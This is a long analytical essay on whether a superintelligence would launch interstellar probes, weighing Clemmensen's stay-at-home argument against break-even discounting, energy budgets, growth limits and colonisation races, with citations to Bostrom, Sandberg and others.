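The change of goals that Clemmensen allowed for could matter more. If the chance of such a change were one in a million per subjective year, a mind running at human speed could ignore it. A mind running a million times faster would average one change per calendar year, and its goal would have only about a 0.02% chance of lasting the 8.4 years until the earliest reply.

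The hazard might not stay constant, though. A mind might make most of the discoveries that change its goal early on, and one that understood its own design as well as Clemmensen supposed could try to protect its goal. The risk of its goal changing is also a reason to launch probes early, because a probe built with the present goal could keep pursuing it after the mind at home had changed.

Thinking faster would also make it harder to predict what anyone at home would want by the time a probe reported back, because a civilisation of fast minds would change more in a year. It would not make forecasts about an uninhabited planet any worse.

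### What happens before a reply arrives

Speed does change how much the agent can finish in the meantime. An agent that thinks a million times faster than a person could finish a research project requiring ten human years of pure thought in about five minutes. It could complete more than 800,000 of these, one after another, before the earliest possible reply from the nearest star. Many of the questions it had when it launched the probe would no longer interest it, which supports Clemmensen's view that returned information is worth little. Projects that depend on moving matter would gain much less. Faster thought might produce a better mining machine, but the machine would still need time to reach an asteroid and dig.

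Planning would take very little calendar time. If the agent postponed a launch by one day, it would gain about 2,700 subjective years to improve the probe, and the colony would start only a day later.

The greatest difficulty for Clemmensen may be that fast minds are hard to keep united. Cannell thought a strong central controller would be unlikely or impossible at a billion times human speed, because news would travel slowly compared with thought. Groups would diverge, as isolated peoples once did on Earth. One of his readers concluded that if every acre held its own isolated culture, it would be surprising if none ever launched a probe. Clemmensen's argument requires all of them to stay at home. He relied on fast thinking to make a probe's return worthless, but that same speed weakens his assumption that one superintelligence would control the whole system.

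## When does a probe earn more than the mass it uses?

Clemmensen's argument from opportunity cost doesn't depend on how fast a superintelligence thinks. It compares two uses of the same mass, as a probe or as a computer, so it should have a numerical answer. Clemmensen gave no numbers when he made the argument in September 1996. He wrote that the probe's usefulness as a computer made one side of the ratio very large, and that he didn't see "any equivalent large value" on the other side. The obvious candidate for such a value is the output of a star.

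### The break-even rule

Suppose a superintelligence has one unit of some resource, such as energy or working computers. At home the unit grows at a constant rate g, so after t years it has become e^(gt) units. If the superintelligence spends the unit on a probe instead, it has nothing until year T. From then on the probe returns y units a year, and each of these grows at home at the same rate g. By year t, the returns have grown to

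(y/g) × (e^(g(t-T)) - 1)

Dividing this by e^(gt), the size of the unit kept at home, gives (y/g) × (e^(-gT) - e^(-gt)). The last term shrinks towards zero as the years pass, so the probe eventually comes out ahead if

y × e^(-gT) / g > 1

This is also the present value of the probe's returns at a discount rate of g. The agent's patience doesn't appear in it because growth at home sets the discount rate. An agent whose own discount rate was higher than g would use its own rate instead. The break-even growth rate is the value of g that makes the left side equal to 1.

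Dividing by g means that a star's long life adds almost nothing to its value when growth at home is fast. At a growth rate of 74% a year, the star's whole future output is worth only as much as its first 16 months of output (1/0.74 is about 1.35 years), even if it shines for billions of years.

### A star's output against a probe's cost

The easiest way to estimate y is to count energy. At a tenth of light speed, Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe would have about 4.5 × 10^15 joules of kinetic energy. A larger budget of 1.2 × 10^18 joules would launch a 2.65-tonne probe at the same speed.

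The sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year carries about 5.5 × 10^24 joules, or 4.6 million times that budget. The Sun's total output in a year is about 1.2 × 10^34 joules, which is 10^16 times the budget. A probe that eventually collected all the light of a Sun-like star would therefore have a y of 10^16. (The very nearest star is a dim red dwarf, but Alpha Centauri A, which is slightly brighter than the Sun, is only a little further away.)

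With y at 10^16 and a delay of 50 years, the break-even growth rate is about 0.74 a year. Capacity at home would have to double about every 11 months for the whole 50 years to make the probe a bad investment. The table gives the break-even rate for other returns and delays, with the doubling time in brackets.

| Yearly return on one unit (y) | 8.4 years | 50 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% (3.6 years) | 5.7% (12 years) | 0.9% (74 years) |
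| 1 million | 159% (5 months) | 30% (2.3 years) | 3.4% (20 years) |
| 10^16 | 421% (2 months) | 74% (11 months) | 7.9% (9 years) |

The break-even rate depends much more on the delay than on the size of the return. In the 50-year column, cutting y by a factor of ten billion lowers the rate only from 74% to 30%, because growth at home is exponential and about 33 doublings make up for that factor. A delay ten times longer cuts the rate to about a tenth.

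Near the break-even rate, a small change in growth reverses the decision on whether to launch a probe. With y at 10^16 and a 50-year delay, the probe is worth two million times the mass it uses if capacity at home doubles every 18 months, and 13 times that mass if it doubles every year. If capacity doubles every six months, the probe is worth only about 6 × 10^(-15) times the mass it uses. Clemmensen's conclusion could therefore be right for a superintelligence whose industry is growing explosively, but badly wrong for one whose industry is growing half as fast.

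At the break-even rate, a unit kept at home has multiplied y/g times by year T, or about 1.3 × 10^16 times in the 50-year example. For Clemmensen to be right in that example, each tonne kept at home has to become about 13 million billion tonnes, or do the work of that many, by year T.

### At ordinary interest rates

Human investors usually accept returns far below 74% a year. At rates like theirs, whether a probe earns more than the mass it uses depends mostly on how long the trip takes. These are the discount factors for longer delays.

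| Yearly rate | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years | 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 3% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 3 × 10^(-7) | 9 × 10^(-14) | 7 × 10^(-66) |
| 7% | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 6 × 10^(-16) | 4 × 10^(-31) | 10^(-152) |
| 10% | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10^(-22) | 4 × 10^(-44) | 7 × 10^(-218) |

At a tenth of light speed, a probe to the nearest star has a delay of 56.2 years, including ten years of building. If it collects only as much light as the Earth receives from the Sun, the present value of that energy is about 170,000 times the energy used for the launch, even at a discount rate of 10% a year. The discounted return would far exceed the launch energy at any interest rate common today.

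At 1% of light speed the delay is about 434 years, and whether the probe is worthwhile depends on the discount rate and on how much the colony builds. The slower probe needs only a hundredth of the launch energy, which helps a little. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a colony that captures as much sunlight as Earth does still returns 34,000 times the energy used, after discounting. At 7%, the same colony returns far less than was used. To break even, it would have to capture about 2,400 times as much light, which is still only a millionth of the star's output. At 10%, even capturing the star's entire output would barely make up for the energy used. Slow probes therefore suit only patient agents, or agents whose home economy has nearly stopped growing.

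### What the simple example leaves out

The figure of 10^16 includes only the probe's kinetic energy. It leaves out the resources needed to build the launcher, the energy the launcher wastes, the light the colony fails to capture and the probes that dust destroys on the way. It also depends on the colony working at full size in year 50.

The launcher could easily cost more than the energy. Parkin (2018), in *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model*, designed a ground-based laser to push small reflective sails to Alpha Centauri at a fifth of light speed. He estimated a capital cost of $8.0 billion for the laser system and an energy cost of $6 million for each sail. If the laser launched only one probe, the launcher would cost over 1,300 times as much as the energy. Yet applying that factor to the 50-year example changes the break-even doubling time only from 11 months to 14.

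A launcher would normally send more than one probe. *The Economics of Interstellar Flight* (Lubin and Cohen, 2021) describes a laser array that could launch hundreds of tiny spacecraft a day, or about 100,000 a year. If Parkin's launcher could work at that pace, its capital cost divided among the first year's probes would be $80,000 each, compared with $6 million each for energy. However, neither design's probes would stop at the target, and a probe has to stop before it can build anything.

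Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated the resources needed to launch probes that can brake. They assumed each probe carries a rocket for slowing down and is accelerated by a fixed machine, such as a coilgun (a long electromagnetic launcher), with at least 50% efficiency. The replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, has a mass of 30 grams in their main model, with an upper limit of 500 tonnes.

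Most of a probe's launch mass is fuel for braking. At half the speed of light, a 30-gram replicator with a fission rocket needs a launch mass of about 31 tonnes, roughly a million times its own. At a tenth of light speed, the same rocket equation gives a ratio of about 12 to 1. The 2.65-tonne probe in the example could therefore deliver a replicator of around 200 kilograms, since its 2.65 tonnes already includes the braking fuel.

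Armstrong and Sandberg studied trips to other galaxies, at much higher speeds than a trip to the nearest star requires. They calculated that launching fusion-powered probes towards every reachable galaxy, about 1.5 billion probes, would take six hours of the Sun's output, even if solar collectors captured only a third of it. With 500-tonne replicators, it would take 11,400 years of output. They considered the first figure trivial on a human scale and the second trivial on a cosmic one, but an investor with a high discount rate would care a lot about the difference.

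They also estimated how long a colony would take to build its collectors. In their scenario, machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the energy to mine the planet, turn half its material into more collectors and put these into orbit. Each batch of material takes five years to process. The machines finish dismantling the planet after 31 years and do most of the mining in the last four.

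With these figures, the break-even rule can account for more of the real losses and delays. Suppose the probe goes to a Sun-like star 4.2 light years away, the launcher wastes half its energy, and the colony takes 31 years to build collectors that capture a third of the star's light. The total delay is the travel time, the construction time and the 4.2 years the first message takes to reach home. The table shows how quickly capacity at home would have to double to make each of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes a bad investment.

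| Braking rocket and speed | Energy per probe, 30 g replicator | Break-even doubling time, 30 g | Break-even doubling time, 500 t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 50% of light speed | 4.9 × 10^20 J | 12 months | 27 months |
| Fusion, 80% | 9.0 × 10^20 J | 12 months | 26 months |
| Antimatter, 99% | 3.2 × 10^18 J | 10 months | 18 months |

A 500-tonne replicator is 17 million times heavier than a 30-gram one and needs proportionally more energy, but the break-even doubling time only roughly doubles. The simple example ignores some real resource demands, but no plausible error in them would change the result as much as a modest error in the growth rate at home.

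For the slower probe, which uses less mass and travels at a tenth of light speed, the same assumptions give a delay of 77 years and a break-even doubling time of 18 months. That happens to be the pace of improvement in computers that Clemmensen cited. If a kilogram kept at home caused growth at that pace, launching the probe would only break even. But most of that improvement came from better designs, not from extra mass.

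Material growth could be faster still. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the collecting area multiplies about 4 × 10^16 times in 31 years, an average doubling time of less than seven months. If a superintelligence could run the same machines at home, its growth would exceed every break-even rate in the table until it ran out of planets to dismantle. During that period Clemmensen would be right, and even a perfectly patient agent would do better to keep its mass.

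A slower replicator would not help the probe. Armstrong and Sandberg took their 500-tonne limit from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that needed 500 years to copy itself. At that rate, the 58 doublings needed to process half of Mercury would take about 29,000 years. Growth at home would also be slow if it relied on the same machines.

### Dust, and when to launch

Dust is hard to fit into the rule because the losses it causes depend on distance. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) gives the number of probes needed for one to arrive as about e^(σLρ), where σ is the probe's cross-section, L the distance and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For a probe at constant speed, this exponent and the one in the discount factor both grow with distance, so dust acts like an addition to the discount rate during the flight. Sandberg found a nearly sharp cutoff. A few spare probes are enough up to a certain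 distance, but beyond it the number required grows without limit.

Sending several probes to each target instead of one makes little difference over short distances. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99% of light speed, for journeys of up to billions of light years. In the 50-year example, sending 40 probes instead of one would lower the break-even growth rate from 74% to about 67%.

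Costs also change over time, so a superintelligence has to decide when to launch as well as whether to. Lubin and Cohen report that the price of laser power has halved about every 18 months, and warn that a programme can cost too much if it starts too early and miss opportunities if it starts too late. Waiting for a lower price makes sense only if the probe is close to breaking even. Suppose capacity at home doubles every 18 months and the probe is worth two million times its cost, as in the earlier example. An 18-month delay would save half the probe's cost but lose half its value, or a million times that cost.

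Sandberg's rule is that an agent should delay launching a probe if a faster one, launched later, would still arrive first. Raising the speed from 10% to 11% of light speed shortens the trip to the nearest star by 3.8 years, so a superintelligence should be willing to wait up to that long for the improvement if the faster probe uses no more resources.

If the colony launches more probes of its own, the first launch gains more than one star. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that this spreads the capital cost of the first probe over all the later generations, which are economically free. Suppose each colony founds two more, and each new colony yields its benefit 50 years after its parent does. At a growth rate of 3% a year, the later generations together raise the value of the first probe by about 80%. At 74% they add practically nothing, because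 a benefit delayed by another 50 years loses nearly all its value.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that discounting need not eventually stop an expansion already under way, even though the agent discounts exponentially and the speed of light limits its resources to polynomial growth, meaning no faster than some fixed power of time. The present value of the resources used for a probe launched 100 million years from now shrinks by the same discount factor as the present value of its return, apart from a constant. The break-even rule gives the same result because it includes the delay between committing resources to a probe and receiving its benefits, but not the launch date. If a probe is worth launching today, a similar one will be worth launching later, provided that growth at home has not sped up.

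### Would a superintelligence have any use for more mass?

The rule assumes every unit is equally useful, which may be unfair to Clemmensen. A superintelligence with a whole solar system of computers might gain very little from a second solar system. Bostrom examined this possibility in the 1996 reply that Clemmensen quoted in full on 25 September.

He supposed that the superintelligence wants to carry out as many valuable computations as it can during its lifetime. At any moment it has some capital, perhaps its mass or its available energy. It can invest part of this in a project that yields a return later, but it then loses the computing that this part would have done in the meantime. Whether to invest depends on a function f, which gives the power to do valuable computation for each amount of capital K.

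Clemmensen's argument depends on an odd pair of assumptions. The probe's mass must be valuable at home, or launching it would sacrifice nothing, yet a vastly larger mass in another star system must be worth very little.

A superintelligence could have reason not to send a probe if its utility rose steadily with capital and then went flat at some critical amount. At that amount, losing a kilogram would lower its utility, while gaining one would add nothing. Bostrom replied that this isn't enough to rule out colonisation, because different superintelligences would start with different amounts of capital. Those below the critical amount would send probes to reach it. New capital arrives in large chunks, a planet or a solar system at a time, so most of them would overshoot. They would then have spare mass and little to lose by using it for further missions.

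This is a good objection to the claim that no superintelligence would ever leave home, but its last step is weaker than the others. Having little to lose from another mission isn't a reason to launch one. And if the critical amount were smaller than a single solar system, a superintelligence might have all it wanted from the start and stay at home whatever its discount rate.

Bostrom concluded that f would need the shape of an "inverted exponential". At every level of capital above some starting value, losing slightly more would have to reduce computing power greatly, while gaining slightly more would have to add almost nothing. The constants would also have to be extreme, because the investment is tiny compared with the superintelligence's capital and, after a delay of perhaps a thousand years, the gains could last for billions.

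A simple function with this general shape is

f(K) = 1 - e^(-K/k)

The value of K kilograms of computing capital, 1 - e^(-K/k), rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. The first k kilograms provide 63% of the maximum value. Giving up a probe of mass m reduces the value by e^(-K/k) × (e^(m/k) - 1), while doubling the capital from K to 2K increases it by e^(-K/k) × (1 - e^(-K/k)). When K is much larger than k, and k is much larger than m, the gain is about k/m times the loss.

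Suppose the superintelligence has 10^27 kilograms, about half the mass of Jupiter, and a probe uses 2,650 kilograms. For the saturating function, let k be 10^25 kilograms, so the superintelligence already has 100 times the mass at which returns level off. The table compares this function with three others that level off more gradually or not at all.

| Value of capital | Gain from doubling, divided by loss from launching | In this example |
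|---|---|---|
| Proportional to K | K/m | 4 × 10^23 |
| Square root of K | 0.83 K/m | 3 × 10^23 |
| Logarithm of K | 0.69 K/m | 3 × 10^23 |
| 1 - e^(-K/k) | k/m | 4 × 10^21 |

Saturation, the levelling off of value as resources grow, lowers the ratio of the probe's return to the value of its mass by a factor of about 100. The case for launching is still overwhelming, because saturation makes both a second solar system and the probe's few tonnes nearly worthless.

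Launching is a mistake only if m is more than about 0.69k. For a 2,650-kilogram probe, that means k must be less than 3.8 tonnes. The first 3.8 tonnes of computers would then have given a superintelligence with half the mass of Jupiter 63% of all the value it could ever get from computing. Such an agent is possible, but it would have little reason to turn planets into computers.

Delay reduces the value of a launch. Once the home system has stopped growing, the size of that reduction depends on the agent's own discount rate, including any yearly risk of losing the benefit. In the saturating example, a gain 50 years away justifies the launch unless that rate is above 99% a year. With Bostrom's delay of a thousand years, the launch isn't justified if the rate is above 5%. A mildly impatient superintelligence whose home system has stopped growing might therefore settle near stars but ignore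 distant ones.

### Parallel computation

Finally, Bostrom argued that f would not level off fast enough if "any considerable degree of parallelization" were possible. Parallel computation divides work among many machines running at the same time. If a superintelligence wants to prove a million unrelated theorems, doubling its computers roughly doubles the number it can prove in a year. The value of capital is then roughly proportional to K, and another solar system is worth about as much as the first.

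Some computations can't be split up this way because each step needs the result of the one before. If a superintelligence cared only about finishing one such calculation, extra computers would soon stop helping, and Clemmensen's plan for a neutron star would make more sense because it aims at speed. But an extra kilogram at home would do little for that calculation either, so the superintelligence would lose almost nothing by sending it away.

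Clemmensen did not dispute any of this in his reply. He called Bostrom's message "a good description" of his discussion with Hanson and briefly clarified his own position before ending the reply early.

In 2012 Bostrom went further and argued that acquiring resources could remain worthwhile under "steeply declining returns". Once a superintelligence can build self-reproducing probes, it needs only one successful launch to gradually colonise much of the observable universe. He allowed for exceptions, and listed a very high discount rate among the reasons a superintelligence might never develop a given technology.

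Bostrom's argument requires that nothing else outweighs the remaining benefit, and for a heavily saturated agent, almost any other consideration could. In the example with k at 10^25 kilograms, the second solar system adds about 4 × 10^(-44) of the total value that computing could ever provide. That is far more than the agent loses by using the probe's mass, but a one in 10^40 chance that the colony would return and destroy its founder would be enough reason not to launch.

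## How long can the returns to local computation stay high?

The break-even rule assumes that capacity at home grows at the same rate forever. Fast growth can justify postponing a launch while it lasts. If a superintelligence's industry doubles every year, the superintelligence can invest the material for one probe at home and have enough for 1,024 probes after ten years. But Clemmensen needed a reason never to leave, and fast growth is such a reason only if it never slows down.

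### Forty-four doublings

Damon Binder's 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, puts humanity's energy use at about 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts). The Sun gives off 2.1 × 10^13 times as much, so an economy that started at today's size could double about 44 times before it needed more than the Sun's whole output. After 13 doublings it would use all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the other 31 would need collectors in space.

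Growth at the break-even rate would use up these doublings too soon. In the earlier example, a probe returned nothing for 50 years and then each year returned 10^16 times the resources put into it. Capacity at home had to grow by 74% a year to match that. At that rate, the home economy would be using the Sun's whole output after about 41 years, about nine years before the probe's first return.

The same limit of 44 doublings applies to any mission, so the average growth rate over T years is at most 30.7/T, where 30.7 is the natural logarithm of 2.1 × 10^13. The table compares this maximum with the break-even rates for two sizes of colony.

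| Delay | Highest possible average growth at home | Break-even rate if the colony returns 10^16 units a year | Break-even rate if it returns 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 years | 365% | 421% | 159% |
| 50 years | 61% | 74% | 30% |
| 500 years | 6.1% | 7.9% | 3.4% |

The home economy runs out of sunlight before it can match a colony that uses a whole star, but it could still outgrow a smaller one.

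The limit also changes how much the home economy loses by launching a probe. The probe in the example takes 1.2 × 10^18 joules, or about 18.5 hours of present human energy use. If the home economy reinvests everything it produces, losing that energy delays its growth by 18.5 hours, so it reaches the Sun's full output 18.5 hours later. A colony that captures all the light of a similar star makes up the loss in its first 18.5 hours at full size. The delay is the same at any growth rate, even if the home economy doubles every month.

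A perfectly patient agent that wanted to maximise its total energy would therefore launch at once. Waiting a year would cut the setback to about nine hours, but would also lose a year of the colony's output. An agent that discounted at 10% a year for reasons of its own would launch too, since the colony would be worth about 2,000 times what the agent lost to the setback.

Delay makes more sense if the colony will stay small. If it only ever captured as much light as the Earth receives, it would need 4.6 million years to make up for 18.5 hours of the Sun's full output. With growth of 74% a year at home, a patient agent would do best to wait about 20 years before launching. By then its economy would be 3.4 million times larger, the launch would set it back by a fiftieth of a second, and the colony would make up the loss in 16 months.

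### More computing from each watt

A superintelligence wants energy mainly for computing, and it could also get more computing from the same energy. Binder's figures for a current AI server are about 30 quadrillion simple operations a second on 12 kilowatts, or 2.5 × 10^12 operations per joule. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^(-21) joules. If each operation erased one bit, computers could become about 140 million times more efficient (27 more doublings) before reaching that minimum.

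A computer that avoided erasing bits could in principle beat this limit, but Seth Lloyd's limit of about 5 × 10^50 operations a second per kilogram would still apply. *The future of growth* (2017) quotes his estimate that computers were then 40 orders of magnitude short of it, and that doubling every two years would close the gap in 250 years. At Clemmensen's pace of doubling every 18 months, it would take about 200 years. Lloyd thought the trend was highly unlikely to continue for that long.

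Efficiency gains could save part of Clemmensen's argument. With 27 extra doublings, computing at home could keep growing at the break-even rate for about 66 years, longer than the 50-year mission. But the colony could use the same better designs that produce this growth, so it gives the agent little reason to keep the probe's mass at home.

### How fast could an automated economy grow?

The 44 doublings might take a thousand years or only a few, depending on how quickly machines can build more machines. Several recent estimates assume that AI and robots have replaced human labour, which removes the usual limit on growth.

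In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder used American government data on what 398 industries buy from one another to calculate the fastest rate at which the economy could reproduce its factories and equipment if it reinvested everything. He assumed no new technology beyond what it takes to automate labour. After allowing for robots, computers, costlier mining and construction delays, he got growth rates of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, or doubling times between 1.2 years and nine months. The lower rate is for factories that run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, and the higher rate is for factories that never stop.

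The break-even rate of 0.74 falls inside this range, so an automated economy using roughly today's machines might grow just about fast enough to compete with an interstellar probe while the growth lasted. If the economy's owners consumed some of the output, Binder's growth rates would fall to between 0.32 and 0.57.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also estimated an initial doubling time of about a year. They compared the value of American factories' output with the value of the factories themselves, and separately estimated how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper. Judging by other industries, they think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. As an upper bound on the growth rate, they suggest doubling in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations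 can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a similar range of doubling times, from a few years or months at first to perhaps days or weeks at the peak.

Animals are weak evidence of how fast factories could multiply, since animals don't have to make computer chips. Binder's fourth post uses physics instead. A solar power system can't multiply faster than it produces the energy needed to build another one. He sketched a system with very thin panels that last one year instead of 25, and estimated that it could generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. After he included the factories and supply chain delays, his estimate of the shortest doubling time was between ten days and a month. He warned that robots and chips have longer supply chains, which might slow the growth of the whole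 economy.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to reach the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use growing at 2.3% a year | 30 years | 1,350 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, some output consumed | 1.2 to 2.2 years | 54 to 96 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, everything reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years | 32 to 52 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, first robots | about 1 year | 44 years |
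| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, fastest solar power | 10 days to 1 month | 1.2 to 3.7 years |

The first row is a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, reported in *The future of growth*. The other rows assume a constant doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar give a pattern for the economy as a whole in which the doubling time halves after every three doublings. If it started at one year and followed this pattern, all 44 doublings would take just under six years. The later doublings would probably take longer than the pattern implies, because machines would have to travel between planets.

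The faster the home economy grows, the sooner it reaches the limit. If it doubled every month, a probe would be a terrible investment this year but a good one in four years. Slow growth wouldn't support Clemmensen's argument either, because a probe to a nearby star would then immediately be a better investment than anything local. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* forecasts growth orders of magnitude below what theorists of explosive growth expect. If that forecast is right, the return to local computation may never be high enough to keep a patient agent at home.

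### Interest rates

If investors expected an economy to grow this fast, their expectations might already affect interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that advanced AI would raise inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates whether it turned out well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect growth above 30% a year to make them far richer, and no reason if they expect AI to kill them. Either expectation would reduce the supply of loans and push rates up.

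Chow and colleagues studied inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher long-term interest rates tended to come before faster growth. They found similar results using inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

Some long-term interest rates have so far fallen rather than risen on news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI*, studied 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. The interest rates on some long-term American government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, mostly around releases that led forecasters to expect faster progress. In a simple model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of some extreme outcome, such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi point out other possible explanations. For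 example, AI might enrich people who save a lot, and their extra savings would push interest rates down.

Interest rates can also stay low while the economy grows quickly. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the extra return on shares in that model rises from 6% to over 20%. Wachter and Wachter find a milder version of this pattern. They estimate that investors expect long-term growth of about 7% a year, with safe rates only half a percentage point higher than before and the extra return on shares up by about three points.

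The return on shares is more relevant to Clemmensen's argument than the yield on safe bonds. A superintelligence deciding whether to build a probe would compare it with a factory, which can be very profitable even when safe bonds pay almost nothing. Low bond yields are therefore poor evidence against a high return to local computation.

Even where fast growth does raise interest rates, they should fall again when that growth ends. Under the Ramsey rule, with no pure time preference and an η of 1, the discount rate equals the growth rate. Growth of 44 doublings spread over a thousand years would therefore give an average discount rate of 3.1% a year, close to the rate the British government uses for roads and railways.

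### Growth after the solar system is full

Once a civilisation has used up its own system, it can keep growing only by reaching other stars. Suppose it expands in all directions at a constant speed v. After t years it has settled a sphere with volume

V = (4π/3) × (vt)³

If a civilisation expands at a constant speed through evenly spread stars, its resources grow in proportion to t³, where t is the number of years since expansion began. Their annual growth rate is then 3/t, which is 30% after ten years, 3% after a hundred and 0.3% after a thousand.

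The speed v cancels out, so a civilisation that expands at a tenth of light speed has the same growth rate at a given age as one that expands at light speed, though it has a thousandth of the territory. Each doubling takes 26% of the time already elapsed, so after a thousand years the next doubling takes 260 years.

Growth would actually be even slower, because the Milky Way is a disc roughly a thousand light years thick and an expanding sphere soon extends past its top and bottom. The number of stars reached then grows more nearly in proportion to t², and the growth rate falls to about 2/t. Better technology could add to growth for a while, but *The future of growth* cites a calculation by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that computing power can't keep doubling at its historical pace for more than 600 years, even in a civilisation that expands at the speed of light.

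Cubic growth makes long journeys much easier to justify than a constant growth rate does. Suppose a civilisation that has been expanding for 1,000 years considers a mission that will take another 10,000. Its growth rate is now 0.3% a year. If that rate continued, resources invested elsewhere would multiply by about 10^13 by the time the mission ended. With cubic growth, they would multiply by 11³, or 1,331. Hanson later reached a related result for competing colonists, who wait for growth to slow before they launch.

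Clemmensen's superintelligence doesn't have this alternative because it never sends the first probe, so its resources stop growing instead of growing at a rate of 3/t.

### Which way does the rate jump?

Clemmensen expected the discount rate to change suddenly once the superintelligence had put all its local resources to use. But a rate based on opportunity cost would probably start to fall well before the last asteroid was gone. Binder tested how growth would change as miners turned to poorer deposits. With factories running around the clock, and before he allowed for construction delays, his automated economy could grow by 0.79 a year. If mining and drilling needed five times as much equipment for the same output, growth fell to 0.50, and at 20 times as much it fell to 0.17. Most of this drop came from oil and gas, which a solar-powered economy would not need, so the figures may not apply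 to asteroids. But the return would fall for the same reason wherever machines used up the easiest material first.

Clemmensen could answer that a probe would then have to be made from working computers, but a superintelligence that used the Sun's whole output would give up very little. The launch energy in the example would equal three billionths of a second of that output.

He could also answer that growth would continue in another form. Turning its computers into a neutron star was supposed to make them a million to a billion times faster, equivalent to 20 to 30 further doublings, and a kilogram sent away before the collapse would miss that speedup. But the gain would come only once, and a colony with enough material could go through the same collapse at its own star.

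Clemmensen's best answer might be that a superintelligence would still be impatient, and would still risk losing the benefit each year, after growth at home had stopped. If the impatience and risk were high enough, it would stay at home anyway. But Clemmensen would then need to show that every superintelligence is impatient, which is what Hanson asked him to prove.

### Waiting for a faster ship

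Even an agent that has decided to leave may have reason to wait, since a better ship could overtake one that left earlier. For a journey of L light years, Sandberg gives the condition for a wait of d years as

L × (1/v₁ - 1/v₂) > d

Here v₁ is the speed of a ship that leaves now and v₂ the speed of the later ship, both as fractions of the speed of light. The left side is the travel time the faster ship saves. Longer journeys justify longer waits. An increase from 10% to 11% of light speed justified a wait of 3.8 years for the nearest star, and it would justify a wait of about 900 years for a trip of 1,000 light years. On a trip of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, a speed increase of one part in a billion justifies a wait of about a year.

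The speed of light limits how long the returns to local computation can stay high. If a ship could already travel to the nearest star at a tenth of light speed, no later ship could shorten the trip by more than 37.8 years. The most it could save falls to 4.2 years if the first ship could travel at half the speed of light, and to about 15 days at 99%.

A superintelligence could also reach higher speeds by using more resources instead of waiting for better engines. Sandberg considers a civilisation that can turn matter into energy perfectly. If it makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and uses the rest to power them, they reach √(1 - f²) times the speed of light. Using half the mass as fuel gives 87% of light speed, and nine tenths gives 99.5%. After that, even much more fuel adds hardly any speed, so there is little point in waiting to accumulate it.

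Waiting also has disadvantages, and rivals could make them large. Sandberg analysed a race between two groups that start from the same place at the same time. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources wins everywhere, because it can send a faster probe to every target its rival chooses. Concentrating on a few targets doesn't help the weaker group, because the stronger one can do the same. The stronger group loses its advantage only if the weaker one surprises it, or if both are already sending probes at the highest speed the probes can survive. Sandberg therefore thinks a weaker group may want to launch early and in secret, while a stronger one can wait for better technology.

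The weaker group might also win by settling nearby stars first. In one of Sandberg's examples, the stronger group has 80% of a solar system's resources and sends probes to a destination 200 light years away at 83% of light speed, arriving after 240 years. The weaker group's probes can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. But if the group first spends some years gathering resources from stars near home, it can launch much faster probes and arrive after 214 years. Less than seven years of gathering is not enough, and more than 40 gives the other group too great a lead.

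This example assumes that the settlers can use new resources as soon as they reach them. Sandberg notes that he and Armstrong had estimated a delay of about 40 years, which would more than cancel a lead of 26 years. Over longer distances, settling nearby first gives a larger lead, so the delay matters less. He concludes that settling nearby first makes sense even for a civilisation with no rivals, because the extra energy lets it travel faster to places further away. A colony at the nearest star could then serve the superintelligence as a launch site, even if it never sent anything home.

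Clemmensen's single controller has no rivals in its own system, so it would only have to worry about civilisations from other stars. If such civilisations exist, Sandberg suggests aiming mainly for the distance at which their territories would begin to meet. Nearer targets are safer but few, and another civilisation has probably claimed the more distant ones.

The expansion of the universe sets the final deadline, because it carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. This happens over billions of years, so an agent that waited a century would lose very roughly one part in 100 million of the reachable galaxies. That is a vast amount of matter, but an agent that discounted by even a millionth of a percent a year would care more about the delay itself than about the lost galaxies. The expansion has practically no effect within our own galaxy, so the stars that Clemmensen's superintelligence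 declined to visit would stay within reach for as long as they shone.

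## What is a colony worth if little comes back from it?

The break-even rule counted everything a colony produced as a return to the superintelligence that launched it. But light captured four light years away doesn't power anything at home, and Clemmensen counted only the mass and information that reach the home system. If he was right, the figure of 10^16 in the earlier example is far higher than a probe's real return.

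### Facts that need a visit

In 1996 Hanson objected that a computer can't work out some facts without the right inputs, and Bostrom answered that a superintelligence need not care about the details of distant regions. Bostrom didn't think this answer made Clemmensen's proposal workable, because he saw "much greater difficulties" in it than in assuming limited curiosity. On 27 September Hanson replied that some superintelligences might care even if most did not.

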